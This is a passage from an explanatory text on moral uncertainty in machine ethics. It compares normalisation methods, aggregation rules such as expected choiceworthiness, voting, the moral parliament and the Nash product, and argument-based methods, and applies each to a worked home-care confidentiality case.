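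Lockhart's method is called range normalisation. If v(x) is the value of option x under some theory, then on a scale from 0 to 10:

range score of x = 10 × (v(x) − lowest v) ÷ (highest v − lowest v)

With the utilitarian's expected values, C scores 10 × (−26 + 30) ÷ (−10 + 30) = 2, as before. The scores from all four lenses in the running case are already on a scale from 0 to 10.

Variance normalisation, which MacAskill and colleagues prefer, uses every score and not only the two extremes. With n options and an average value of μ, it first finds the standard deviation σ, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average, and then divides by it:

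σ = √(sum of (v(x) − μ)² ÷ n)

standardised score of x = (v(x) − μ) ÷ σ

The utilitarian scores of 10, 0 and 2 average 4, so their deviations from the mean are 6, −4 and −2. The squared deviations are 36, 16 and 4, which sum to 56. Dividing by three gives 18.67, whose square root is 4.32. A's standardised score is therefore 6 ÷ 4.32 = 1.39. The original values of −10, −30 and −26 would give the same score, because standardising removes the theory's original zero point and unit.

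| Lens | Average | σ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4.00 | 4.32 | 1.39 | −0.93 | −0.46 |
| Deontological | 4.67 | 4.11 | −1.14 | 1.30 | −0.16 |
| Virtue | 4.67 | 4.11 | −1.14 | −0.16 | 1.30 |
| Care | 5.67 | 4.19 | 1.03 | −1.35 | 0.32 |

The utilitarian lens loses a little influence relative to the others because its scores are slightly more spread out, but C still ranks first at equal weights. The effect is always small with three options, because three scores with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 10 always have a standard deviation between 4.08 and 4.71.

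The two methods give different results when they cover many options. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She could lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. If range normalisation covers all possible options, it treats her lie under the absolute ban as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under utilitarianism, so she must tell the truth. Variance normalisation shrinks the absolutist scores, because they cluster at the two extremes while most of the utilitarian scores lie near the middle.

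A more general argument for variance measures a theory's influence on a decision by how far its scores are from being all equal, since a theory that scored every option the same would have no influence. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance. But if we define distance as the largest single difference, the same argument supports range normalisation, and *Statistical normalization methods* notes that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice. It still concludes that variance is the best of these methods, partly because a separate argument from voting power also supports it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, however, a post by someone who worked on the problem with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, says that the work failed in one sense, because no method emerged as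 clearly the best.

### What normalisation loses

Suppose the service adopts a rule against doing nothing, which removes B from the list. Each lens now has only two options, and range normalisation gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The care ethicist preferred A to C by only 3 points, but her preference now counts for 10, the same as the virtue ethicist's preference for C. A and C tie at 5.0. C was ahead before, so removing B changed the result even though B had the lowest average of the three. Variance normalisation has the same problem, since it always turns two unequal scores into 1 and −1.

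According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let a single theory determine the result is sensitive to irrelevant options. MacAskill and colleagues are not very worried about this, because voters can exploit such sensitivity by misreporting their preferences, but theories aren't agents and can't do so. However, a designer can choose which options to list, and may be able to exploit the sensitivity just as effectively that way.

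Variance also depends on how finely the list divides the options. If the designer splits C into "send the nurse this afternoon" and "send the nurse this evening", with identical scores, the virtue lens's standard deviation rises from 4.11 to 4.24 while the deontological one falls from 4.11 to 3.57. A deontological point then counts about 19% more than a virtue point, only because the list includes two visit times instead of one. Range normalisation doesn't have this problem. MacAskill and colleagues solve it for variance by giving each option a size, so that each of the two visits counts as half an option when the designer calculates the average and the spread.

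Both methods also erase differences in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts animals, at half the value of humans. A world of 100 people and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first view and 500 on the second. Range normalisation scales the 500 down to 100, which reduces the value of the 100 people from 100 to 20, as if starting to care about animals meant caring less about people.

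They reply that they would normalise only theories that have no true comparison with each other, so there is no difference in stakes between the theories to erase. This seems right, but a single theory can still compare the stakes of its own decisions. For a utilitarian, the heart medicine matters more than the vitamin pill, and normalising each decision separately discards that difference too.

The alternative is to normalise once, over the whole range of decisions the person might face. The stakes for a theory can then be high in one case and low in the next. *Statistical normalization methods* prefers this approach, and also proves that normalising case by case can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the case-by-case version, mainly because nobody can survey every possible option. A home-care service could compromise by calculating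 each lens's spread over a few hundred past cases and using those figures for new ones, though the result would depend on which cases it had kept on file.

### Absolute prohibitions

In the running case, the 0 for A expresses only that telling the daughter is the worst of the three options, but a deontologist who calls it forbidden means more than that. A strict absolutist doesn't have an interval scale at all, because she considers any gamble that might lead to the forbidden act worse than the certainty of a permitted one, whatever the odds. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) mentions a voting system by Ecoffet and Lehman that struggled to compare utilitarian scores with verdicts of this kind. A designer can still represent a prohibition by giving the forbidden option a huge negative score, removing it beforehand,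 or grading how serious the breach is.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) uses huge negative scores in an example where a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the first, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door of the second. The utilitarian scores are −2 for the open room and −1 for the closed one. The deontological scores are −1,000 and −10,000, because the robot has a duty to save the person it can see. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a ratio scale, and argue that such gaps cannot be "normalised away". Range normalisation would rescale each pair to 10 for the better room and 0 for the worse, so they must mean that this would misrepresent deontology. But they took the size of the numbers from similar examples in the literature,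 and anyone who doubts that a common unit exists will want a reason for choosing −10,000 over −50.

A finite score also means that enough harm can outweigh a duty. If breaking a confidence scores −10,000 and a collapse scores −100, telling the daughter becomes right once it prevents more than a hundred collapses. This suits threshold deontology, the view that duties are very strong but give way when enough is at stake, and Szabo and colleagues modelled their scores on that view. An absolutist would need a score of minus infinity, which neither normalisation can handle. Two forbidden acts would also come out equally bad, even if one were a lie and the other a murder. And the tiniest credence in the theory would settle the decision, which is an extreme form of the problem called fanaticism.

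Kolker and colleagues list forbidden states separately from the scores, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any negative score. Used as a filter, such a list would remove A before anyone compared B with C. A filter represents absolutism accurately, but it gives deontology a veto, which is hard to justify if the designer has only 25% credence in deontology. It also leaves nothing to choose from if every option is forbidden. Kolker and colleagues also allow ranked classes of value, in which anything in a higher class outweighs everything in the classes below it. With confidentiality in the top class, a service that had to break one of two confidences could still choose the smaller breach.

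A filter is harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. The nurse might let something slip to the daughter, and a ban on any chance of a breach would rule out C along with almost everything else the service does. The usual remedy is to forbid an act only if the probability of a breach exceeds some limit. If the chance of a slip is 3%, C passes with a limit of 5% and fails with a limit of 1%. Kolker and colleagues warn that raising the limit when the benefits are larger soon turns into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

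In the running case, sending the nurse gets an intermediate score, so the breach of confidentiality is graded. Grading assumes that wrongness comes in degrees and that other considerations can outweigh it, as W. D. Ross believed and absolutists deny. It is probably closer to what most people think about medical confidentiality, since few would keep an unconscious patient's secret from an ambulance crew that asked what he had been taking. The ban on torture, which Szabo and colleagues cite as absolute in international law, is a better candidate for a filter.

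## Combining the verdicts by weights, votes or bargaining

Averaging the four scores put C first, but it gave every theory the same weight. Suppose instead that the home-care service has a credence of 0.35 in deontology, 0.30 in utilitarianism, 0.20 in care ethics and 0.15 in virtue ethics. The scores stay as they were. The choice between telling the daughter (A), doing nothing (B) and sending the nurse (C) now depends on the aggregation rule:

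| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory (deontological scores) | 0 | 10 | 4 | B |
| Option most likely to be permissible | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | A or C |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.9 | A |
| Weighted median | 5 | 2 | 4 | A |
| Prohibitions first, then expected choiceworthiness | removed | 4.1 | 4.9 | C |
| Borda voting | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.15 | C |
| Variance voting | 0.056 | −0.118 | 0.063 | C |
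| Moral parliament, before any bargaining | 50% | 35% | 15% | by lot |
| Nash product | 0 | 0 | 4.17 | C |

Every option wins under at least one rule that philosophers have seriously defended.

### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to choose the best option under the theory with the highest credence. Deontology has the highest credence, at 0.35, so the service keeps the secret and does nothing more. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, say the rule is easy to apply and avoids comparing one theory's scores with another's.

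But the answer depends on how you count theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Each version gets 9%, so egoism has the highest credence, and she may have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong. In the patient's case, splitting deontology into a Kantian version (0.20) and a rights-based version (0.15) would give utilitarianism the highest credence, and the service would message the daughter.

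Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two theories count as one if you are certain you will never face a situation where they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Tracy, who is 98% confident that benefits to the worse off matter more but doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of that view. The versions agree about the decision in front of her, but they count as separate theories because they differ in rare cases. Under the rule, she must therefore follow utilitarianism, in which she has 2% credence. This example seems to defeat the rule.

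Ties are a smaller problem. A deontologist who only permits or forbids would allow both B and C. Gustafsson and Torpman amended the rule so that the next most credible theory decides when the favourite permits everything. If the service settled the tie between B and C this way, it would consult a utilitarian, who prefers C.

A related rule, My Favourite Option, picks the option most likely to be permissible. Splitting a theory no longer matters, because the probabilities of its parts are added back together. Utilitarians and care ethicists would permit only A, so A has a 0.50 probability of being permissible. Deontologists would permit B and C, and virtue ethicists only C, so C also has a probability of 0.50.

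Both rules ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is choosing a medicine and is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. She has three options. The first is permissible if chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is extremely wrong if it doesn't matter and permissible if it does. The third is slightly wrong either way. Susan is certain that the third option is not the best one, so neither rule can select it. But MacAskill and colleagues think she should take it, because it is the only one that doesn't risk a grave wrong.

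### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

To take stakes into account, multiply each theory's score by its credence and add up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of x = sum over all theories of (credence × score of x)

- A: 0.30 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.20 × 10 = 5.0
- B: 0.30 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.20 × 0 = 4.1
- C: 0.30 × 2 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.20 × 7 = 4.9

This is the standard formula for decisions under ordinary uncertainty, with moral theories in place of possible outcomes. Its main attraction is that it allows hedging. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Rebecca, who is equally unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She could devote herself wholly to one, or she could give up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation and still have nearly all the pleasure and self-realisation she could get. The middle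 path is sensible, although neither theory ranks it best. C is a less attractive hedge than Rebecca's because a utilitarian gives it only 2, which leaves it 0.1 behind A.

Newberry and Ord give an example in which this rule and the previous two each lead to a different choice. Kira is choosing dinner, and she has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30% in one that counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on eating pork. Her favourite theory recommends the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would plausibly lead her to choose the lentil curry, because according to the theories that count against the other dishes, far more is at stake than her enjoyment of one meal.

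The formula needs scores in a common unit, which may not exist. Even with a common unit, the scores can be so large that the credences hardly matter.

### When a theory with little credence decides

Szabo and colleagues use their firefighting robot to show how this happens. Suppose it has 0.99 credence in utilitarianism, which mildly favours the closed room with perhaps four people in it, and 0.01 in deontology, which strongly favours the open room with one visible person:

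- Open room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98
- Closed room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

The robot enters the open room, against the theory in which it has 99% credence. With these scores, it would do so unless its credence in deontology fell below about 1 in 9,000. This is an example of fanaticism, which Szabo and colleagues were the first to define mathematically.

They call a group of theories dominant if the final ranking of the options matches the ranking that the group alone would produce, and differs from the one that all the other theories would produce. An aggregation rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options you start with, you could add some theories with a total credence of at most k and make them dominant. If this holds for every k, however small, the rule is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager. Ordinary tie-breaking doesn't make a rule fanatical,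 because the definition has to hold for every starting set of theories and options. If two theories have almost equal credence and give opposite scores, a third with 1% credence may reasonably settle the matter, but only because the other two were evenly balanced.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian, since a large enough difference in scores can outweigh any difference in credence. Maximin, which ignores credences and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, is also Pascalian, but only theories with very negative scores can dominate it. A theory with enormous positive scores has no influence because it never supplies the lowest score.

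Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements, the trimmed mean and the weighted median. For the trimmed mean, you sort the theories by their scores for an option, drop theories from each end as long as the credence removed there is no more than k, and take the weighted sum of the rest. With k at 0.1, deontology is dropped and the robot breaks down the closed door. Theories with a total credence of k or less can no longer dominate, though a group with slightly more than k still can. The weighted median, which isn't fanatical for any k, goes further and keeps only the middle score, with at most half the credence above it and at most half below.

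The drawback is that the median is almost completely insensitive to stakes. Any theory with more than 0.5 credence decides every case, even if the matter is trivial under that theory and grave under all the others. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise. In the patient's case, trimming at 0.1 changes nothing, because no credence is that low. The median picks A with a score of 5, which is not its score under any theory. Exactly half the credence is in theories that score A at 10 and half in theories that score it at 0, so the median is the midpoint.

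A defender of expected choiceworthiness can reply that people rightly take a 1% risk of catastrophe seriously when the uncertainty is about facts, so they should take a 1% risk of grave wrongdoing seriously too. This reply is fair if the theories share a unit, but much weaker if a programmer chose the −10,000 to stand for "very wrong". The scores for the home-care case were all normalised to run from 0 to 10, which prevents this kind of fanaticism but also erases any real differences in stakes between the theories.

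### Removing forbidden options first

Another way to respect strong duties is to give them no score. The service removes every option that a prohibition covers and maximises expected choiceworthiness among the rest. This rules out A, and C beats B by 4.9 to 4.1. The rationale is that a right to confidentiality is supposed to limit what people may do for the sake of good results, so it shouldn't be traded against them.

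A designer can limit the veto this gives to one theory by applying a prohibition only if the theory behind it has enough credence. If the threshold is one third, deontology just qualifies with 0.35. If its credence were 0.30, with the other 0.05 added to any other theory, A would stay on the list. The threshold is arbitrary, but the designer can at least set it before hard cases arise.

### Multi-criteria decision analysis

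Engineers and managers have long used a similar formula in multi-criteria decision analysis to compare options on criteria such as cost and safety. The weights there express how important each criterion is, so the method suits a value pluralist better than someone unsure which theory is true.

*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) applies the method to AI ethics. Participants choose criteria, score each option, agree on weights and calculate the weighted sums. They then vary the weights to see when the ranking changes, and finish with a reasoned judgement that may differ from the numerical result. Intrinsic values such as dignity and justice are applied first as a filter, and must also have a weight above zero. The weight requirement does little by itself, since a weight of 0.001 would satisfy it.

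The main example is a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems, with invented scores from 1 to 4. System A scores 4 for accuracy, 2 for privacy and 2 for fairness, and System B scores 3, 4 and 4. System B has the higher weighted score in four of five clinical settings. System A wins only in the emergency department, by 3.4 to 3.3, where accuracy has a weight of 0.7. The result changes when accuracy's weight passes two thirds, so a hospital manager can replace a vague dispute about values with the question of whether accuracy deserves more than twice as much weight as privacy and fairness combined.

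In this example, however, each system has the same score for fairness as for privacy, so moving weight between these two criteria cannot change either system's total. *Axiology and the Evolution of Ethics in the Age of AI* (2025), a forerunner of the framework, had only accuracy and privacy. With equal weights on those two criteria, System B wins by 3.5 to 3.0. Adding fairness and keeping the weights equal doubles its lead, to 3.67 against 2.67. This is the same problem as counting one theory twice, but with criteria instead of theories.

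The 2026 framework also recommends ordinal scores, for example from 1 to 5, and then combines them in a weighted sum, although that requires at least an interval scale. The paper does warn about false precision and acknowledges that easily measured values may crowd out others, such as dignity. Where values have no common measure, it suggests excluding options or using outranking methods, which compare options in pairs.

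### Voting by rank

If a theory supplies only a ranking, voting methods are a natural place to look. MacAskill (2016), in *Normative uncertainty as a voting problem*, suggests a version of the Borda count in which the theories are voters and their credences are the sizes of their votes:

Borda score of x = sum over all theories of (credence × number of options ranked below x)

With three options, a theory's first choice gets 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0. C is first for the virtue ethicist and second for everyone else, so it scores 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.15. A has two first places and two last places and scores 1.00, and B scores 0.85.

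Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule seems to implicitly turn rankings into scores. It treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between second and third. C wins because of this. A utilitarian thinks that C is barely better than doing nothing, yet second place gives it half as many points as A. A defender can reply that when a theory only ranks the options, equal steps at least don't favour any of them. That is a good reason to use Borda for such theories, but not to discard scores that a theory does have.

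Variance voting keeps them, multiplying each theory's standardised scores by its credence and adding up the results. C wins with 0.063, ahead of A with 0.056 and B with −0.118. Expected choiceworthiness ranks A above C. The order changes because the utilitarian and care scores, which both favour A, are slightly more spread out than the others, so standardising shrinks them a little more.

Newberry and Ord object that normalising makes the result sensitive to irrelevant options. The best reply is that without a common unit, every reasonable rule has some fault of this kind.

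In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman applied these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained agents on simple simulated trolley problems, with a separate reward for each moral theory, and tried both a competitive voting system and a form of variance voting. Uncertainty between theories helped curb the extreme behaviour that can come from committing to one. The simulations were tiny and the researchers wrote the rewards themselves, so the experiments are better evidence of how the voting systems work than of whether such an agent would behave well elsewhere.

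### What Arrow's theorem shows

A fault of the Borda rule is that adding an option no theory ranks first can change the winner, and a designer could easily do this by accident. Suppose the service lists two ways of telling the daughter, by phone and by letter, and every theory ranks the letter just below the phone call. With four options, the ranks are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The phone call gets 2.00, the nurse 1.65, doing nothing 1.35 and the letter 1.00, so the phone call wins, whereas the nurse won before the letter was added.

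Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the last century that no voting rule based on rankings can avoid every fault of this sort. If there are at least two voters and at least three options, no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings the voters have.
- If every voter prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
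- No single voter always gets their way.

The Borda rule violates the third condition, as the letter shows. Following the most credible theory violates the last condition, because the deontologist always decides when credences are fixed.

The theorem covers only rules that work from rankings alone, so some writers go too far when they take it to mean that combining moral views is hopeless. Maximising expected choiceworthiness uses scores with a common unit, and it meets versions of all four conditions. The common unit is essential, since Amartya Sen later showed that scores don't help if nobody can compare one voter's scores with another's, and so variance voting also depends on which options are on the list. The theorem also doesn't establish which faults are most serious. The Borda rule's dependence on the list of options matters much less to a designer who can fix the list in advance than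 to one whose list changes daily.

### The moral parliament

The rules so far calculate an answer from the verdicts as they stand. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that the theories negotiate instead. He offered this as a metaphor and admitted it was somewhat under-determined. Newberry and Ord developed it further. Each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its credence. The delegates may trade votes, propose new options or agree on compromises before they vote. Newberry and Ord favour "proportional chances" voting, under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

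In a parliament of 100, the service would have 35 deontologists, 30 utilitarians, 20 care ethicists and 15 virtue ethicists. If they all vote for their favourites, A has a 50% chance, B 35% and C 15%. But some of them can do better by trading votes. Suppose the 20 care ethicists switch from A to C on condition that 10 of the deontologists switch from B to C. The chances become 30% for A, 25% for B and 45% for C. The deontologists' expected score rises from 4.1 to 4.3 and the care ethicists' from 6.05 to 6.15, so both groups have a reason to accept. The virtue ethicists also gain, without changing their votes.

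Proportional chances give delegates a reason to bargain with minorities. Under simple majority voting, a bloc with 51 delegates could ignore the other 49 on every question, but here those 49 still have a 49% chance of winning. A theory also gets no extra delegates for having enormous scores, which removes the usual cause of fanaticism.

The model's weak point is that it doesn't determine where the bargaining ends. The deal just described lowers the utilitarians' expected score from 5.3 to 3.9, so they would presumably make a counter-offer. Newberry and Ord accept that the parliament is a family of possible rules, and see this as partly an advantage, because other rules can be treated as parliaments with different procedures. Drawing lots over whether to reveal a patient's secret is also hard to defend to the patient. In one variant, the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the result,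 but the service then carries out the option with the most votes, which would be A before the deal and C after it.

### The Nash product

Bargaining theory offers a way to replace the imagined debate with a calculation, an approach that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, examine. The usual formula, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with each theory's credence as an exponent:

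Nash product of x = (first theory's score for x)^(its credence) × (second theory's score for x)^(its credence) × …

For C this gives 2^0.30 × 4^0.35 × 10^0.15 × 7^0.20 = 4.17. A and B both get 0, because each has a score of 0 from at least one theory.

Multiplication favors options that every party finds acceptable. An increase from 1 to 2 under one theory raises the product as much as an increase from 5 to 10 under another with the same credence, so the quickest way to improve an option's score is usually to make it better for the party that likes it least. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) places the product between the sum, which ignores inequality between the parties, and maximin, which considers only the worst-off party. It also reports that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue for the sum instead because they find the product too conservative.

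The zeros are a more serious problem. Zero to any positive power is zero, so if each theory's worst option scores zero, even a theory with a credence of 0.001 could rule out an option as effectively as deontology does here. The rule therefore has its own kind of fanaticism. Moore and colleagues avoid this in their study by keeping every score at 1 or more. Adding 1 to each score in the patient's case still gives C, at 5.30 against 3.32 for A and 2.95 for B. But adding 90 to each score narrowly gives A, even though adding a constant isn't supposed to change what a theory means.

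A bargaining theorist would reply that the zero isn't arbitrary, because it stands for what each party gets if the talks fail. In the patient's case, that is presumably option B, since nobody would do anything. A deontologist prefers B to both other options and would refuse every deal, so the service would keep the secret and leave the patient alone. C therefore wins under the Nash product only if the designer measures from each theory's worst option, and the designer would have to defend that choice.

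### Which compromises people endorse

Philosophers mostly test these rules against their own intuitions. Moore and colleagues tested the sum and the product on other people's. They asked American adults online to imagine that a health department had three proposals, each of which would benefit three groups by different amounts, and to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, the groups are equally large and the benefit is a cheaper medical visit:

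| Proposal | First group saves | Second group saves | Third group saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product. When the two rules disagreed like this, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the largest product in 116 of 216 responses and the one with the largest sum in 37. Participants who also saw charts chose the proposal with the largest product in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on the chart. One chart showed the sums as areas, so any bias it introduced should have favoured the sum. The product also did better than maximin and a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

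The charts seem to have helped comprehension a great deal. When both rules recommended the same proposal, people without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, or 42%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Many of them probably didn't work through the figures. The phrase "best compromise" may also have nudged people towards equal shares, and asking "Which proposal is best?" could have produced a different result.

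The findings are most relevant when credences represent shares of a group, because the compromise is then between people, who are owed fair treatment. They are less relevant when one person is unsure which theory is true, because theories are not owed fairness, as Sepielli objected to Lockhart.

The choice between the two rules may also seldom change the verdict. They disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. Moore and colleagues call these figures rough because they depend heavily on how one turns a dilemma into numbers. The patient's case is unusual because the theories conflict so sharply in it.

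### Where the credences come from

All of these rules except maximin need credences, and the credences in the running example are invented. If a credence is one person's confidence in a theory, that person is the natural source, but few people could say whether their confidence in deontology is 0.35 or 0.25. If it is a theory's share of support, a survey could supply it. Home-care patients might well support confidentiality more than their relatives do, so the service would also have to decide whose views to count.

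Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a common procedure for the second kind. Researchers collect people's judgements on simulated dilemmas, infer their preferences, and combine these into a goal for the machine. Szabo and Modgil think that credences from such studies are too general to use unadjusted, because the scenarios leave out facts that affect how much to trust each theory. Rules do badly in situations that nobody foresaw, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles, and predictions of consequences do badly when time or information is short.

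Szabo and Modgil also suggest that a system could learn credences through conversation. In their example, an assistant tells a user called Sally about the carbon footprints of two holidays, and she leans towards Malaga. The assistant reminds her that she usually looks for good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that she will hardly be in the hotel, so sustainability matters more this time. (They call her preference for good value deontological, but the label fits poorly.) An advantage of this method is that people give reasons for their weights. But Sally reports only how important a consideration is on one trip, which is a pluralist's weight and is little evidence of how likely she thinks a moral theory is to be true.

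### Credences that change from option to option

Szabo and Modgil propose a formal method that lets the credence in a theory differ between the options in a single decision. They place their firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The robot can save either a large stock of insulin in one room or an unconscious patient in another, but not both. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict well.

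They therefore give the utilitarian verdict on the insulin room a reliability of 0.1, and the other three verdicts a reliability of 1. For the insulin room, multiplying credence by reliability gives 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.40 for deontology, which become 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to add up to 1. A more cautious method takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. For the patient's room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

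The utilitarian scores are 1 for the insulin room and 0 for the patient's room, and the deontological scores are 0 and 3. With the cautious method, the insulin room has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.2 and the patient's room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also save the patient with the original credences, which give 0.6 and 1.2, so this example doesn't show that the adjustment matters.

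The adjustment can matter a great deal, and in a strange way. Take two options, a and b, and two theories that both prefer a:

| | Score for a | Credence for a | Score for b | Credence for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Theory 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.8 | | 8.2 | |

Option b wins easily, although both theories rank it below a. These credences are possible under Szabo and Modgil's definitions. If both theories start at 0.5, theory 1 has a reliability of 1/9 for a, theory 2 has a reliability of 1/9 for b, and the other two reliabilities are 1, then multiplying and rescaling gives the credences in the table.

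The result violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to put one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that the principle fails for any aggregation rule that is responsive enough to the credences, if the adjustment can turn the original credences into any others. They also construct a version of the hospital case in which two kinds of utilitarianism both favour the insulin, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3, but the robot still saves the patient, by 2.61 to 2.2.

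They defend this as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The usual illustration, though an imperfect one, is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher rate in four of the six largest departments, largely because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison explains the arithmetic well but doesn't make the result more acceptable. At Berkeley, the overall figure was misleading, and the figures for each department were a better guide to whether the university was treating women unfairly. By the same reasoning, the robot should trust the theories' unanimous preference over the total.

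The problem in the patient's case is that being unsure how bad it would be to do nothing can make doing nothing look better. Suppose the service doubts the utilitarian estimate for doing nothing and halves its reliability for B alone. B's expected choiceworthiness rises from 4.1 to 4.82, because its utilitarian score of 0 now counts for less. If the service instead doubts the estimate for telling the daughter and halves its reliability for A alone, A falls from 5.0 to 4.12, because its high utilitarian score now counts for less.

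Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in these ways, or that machines should. But they are right that a theory that relies on predictions deserves less influence when the predictions are poor. A designer can act on this by lowering the credence in that theory equally for every option. Halving the reliability of all three utilitarian verdicts gives 5.41 for C, 4.82 for B and 4.12 for A. Credences that are the same for every option can never overturn a preference that all the theories share.

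## Combining arguments instead of scores

Most of the rules described so far turn each verdict into a number or a rank before combining it with the others. Formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, works with the reasons behind the verdicts. A program records which reasons count against which others, then works out which ones to accept.

### Attack and defence

Phan Minh Dung gave the field its standard form in 1995. An argument is a conclusion with the premises that support it, and an attack is a link from one argument to another that it conflicts with. Here are four arguments about the home-care patient:

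1. The service must not tell his daughter, because he asked it to keep his secret.
2. The service must tell his daughter, because he is in danger and she can help.
3. His request does not bind the service, because he was confused when he made it.
4. He was not confused, because a doctor saw him that morning and found him lucid.

The first two arguments attack each other because their conclusions are incompatible. The third accepts as a premise that he made the request, but attacks the inference from the request to a duty. The fourth attacks a premise of the third. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, call these three kinds of attack rebutting, undercutting and undermining.

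A set of arguments can stand together if no member attacks another and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return. Nothing attacks the fourth argument, so it stands, and the third falls because the fourth attacks it. The first and second attack each other, which leaves two acceptable sets, the first with the fourth and the second with the fourth. The program has therefore settled whether the patient was confused but not what to do.

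Attacks can also come from a moral theory, with an argument for one option attacking an argument for another if the second option does worse by that theory's standard. A utilitarian can compare expected welfare and a deontologist can check a list of duties, and neither has to convert their judgments into the other's units.

### Hypothetical retrospection

Sven Ove Hansson proposed judging a choice by imagining how it would look from each of its possible outcomes. In his example, you can have an apple or toss a coin, which wins you a holiday in Hawaii or nothing. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still defend having taken an even chance of something far better, but if you take the apple, you have no such defence for passing up that chance. So you should toss the coin. Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people can regret a choice over something they could not have known when they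 made it.

Kolker and colleagues, who turned this into a program in 2023, speak instead of "negative retrospection", which means that the decision was faulty given what the person knew at the time. The program has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each option, with their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, construct the argument that the option was acceptable even though it led there.
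3. Compare it with each outcome of the other options, under each theory. The rival argument attacks if the answer to two questions is yes. Did this outcome violate the theory when the rival outcome did not? Was this option expected to do worse by the theory than the rival option?
4. Add up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments face an attack. The total is the option's non-acceptability, and the program chooses the option with the lowest.

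For a utilitarian, "violate" simply means producing less welfare than the rival outcome. The second question protects people from blame for bad luck.

Suppose the home-care service consults only a utilitarian and a deontologist who forbids breaches of confidence. If the service tells the daughter (A), the deontologist can object to every outcome, because each includes a breach that the other options avoid. A's non-acceptability is therefore 1. The utilitarian can object to doing nothing (B) or sending the nurse (C) only if the patient collapses, which has a probability of 0.30 under B and 0.26 under C. The service therefore sends the nurse, the option with the lowest non-acceptability, without having to decide how many collapses would be as bad as one breach of confidence.

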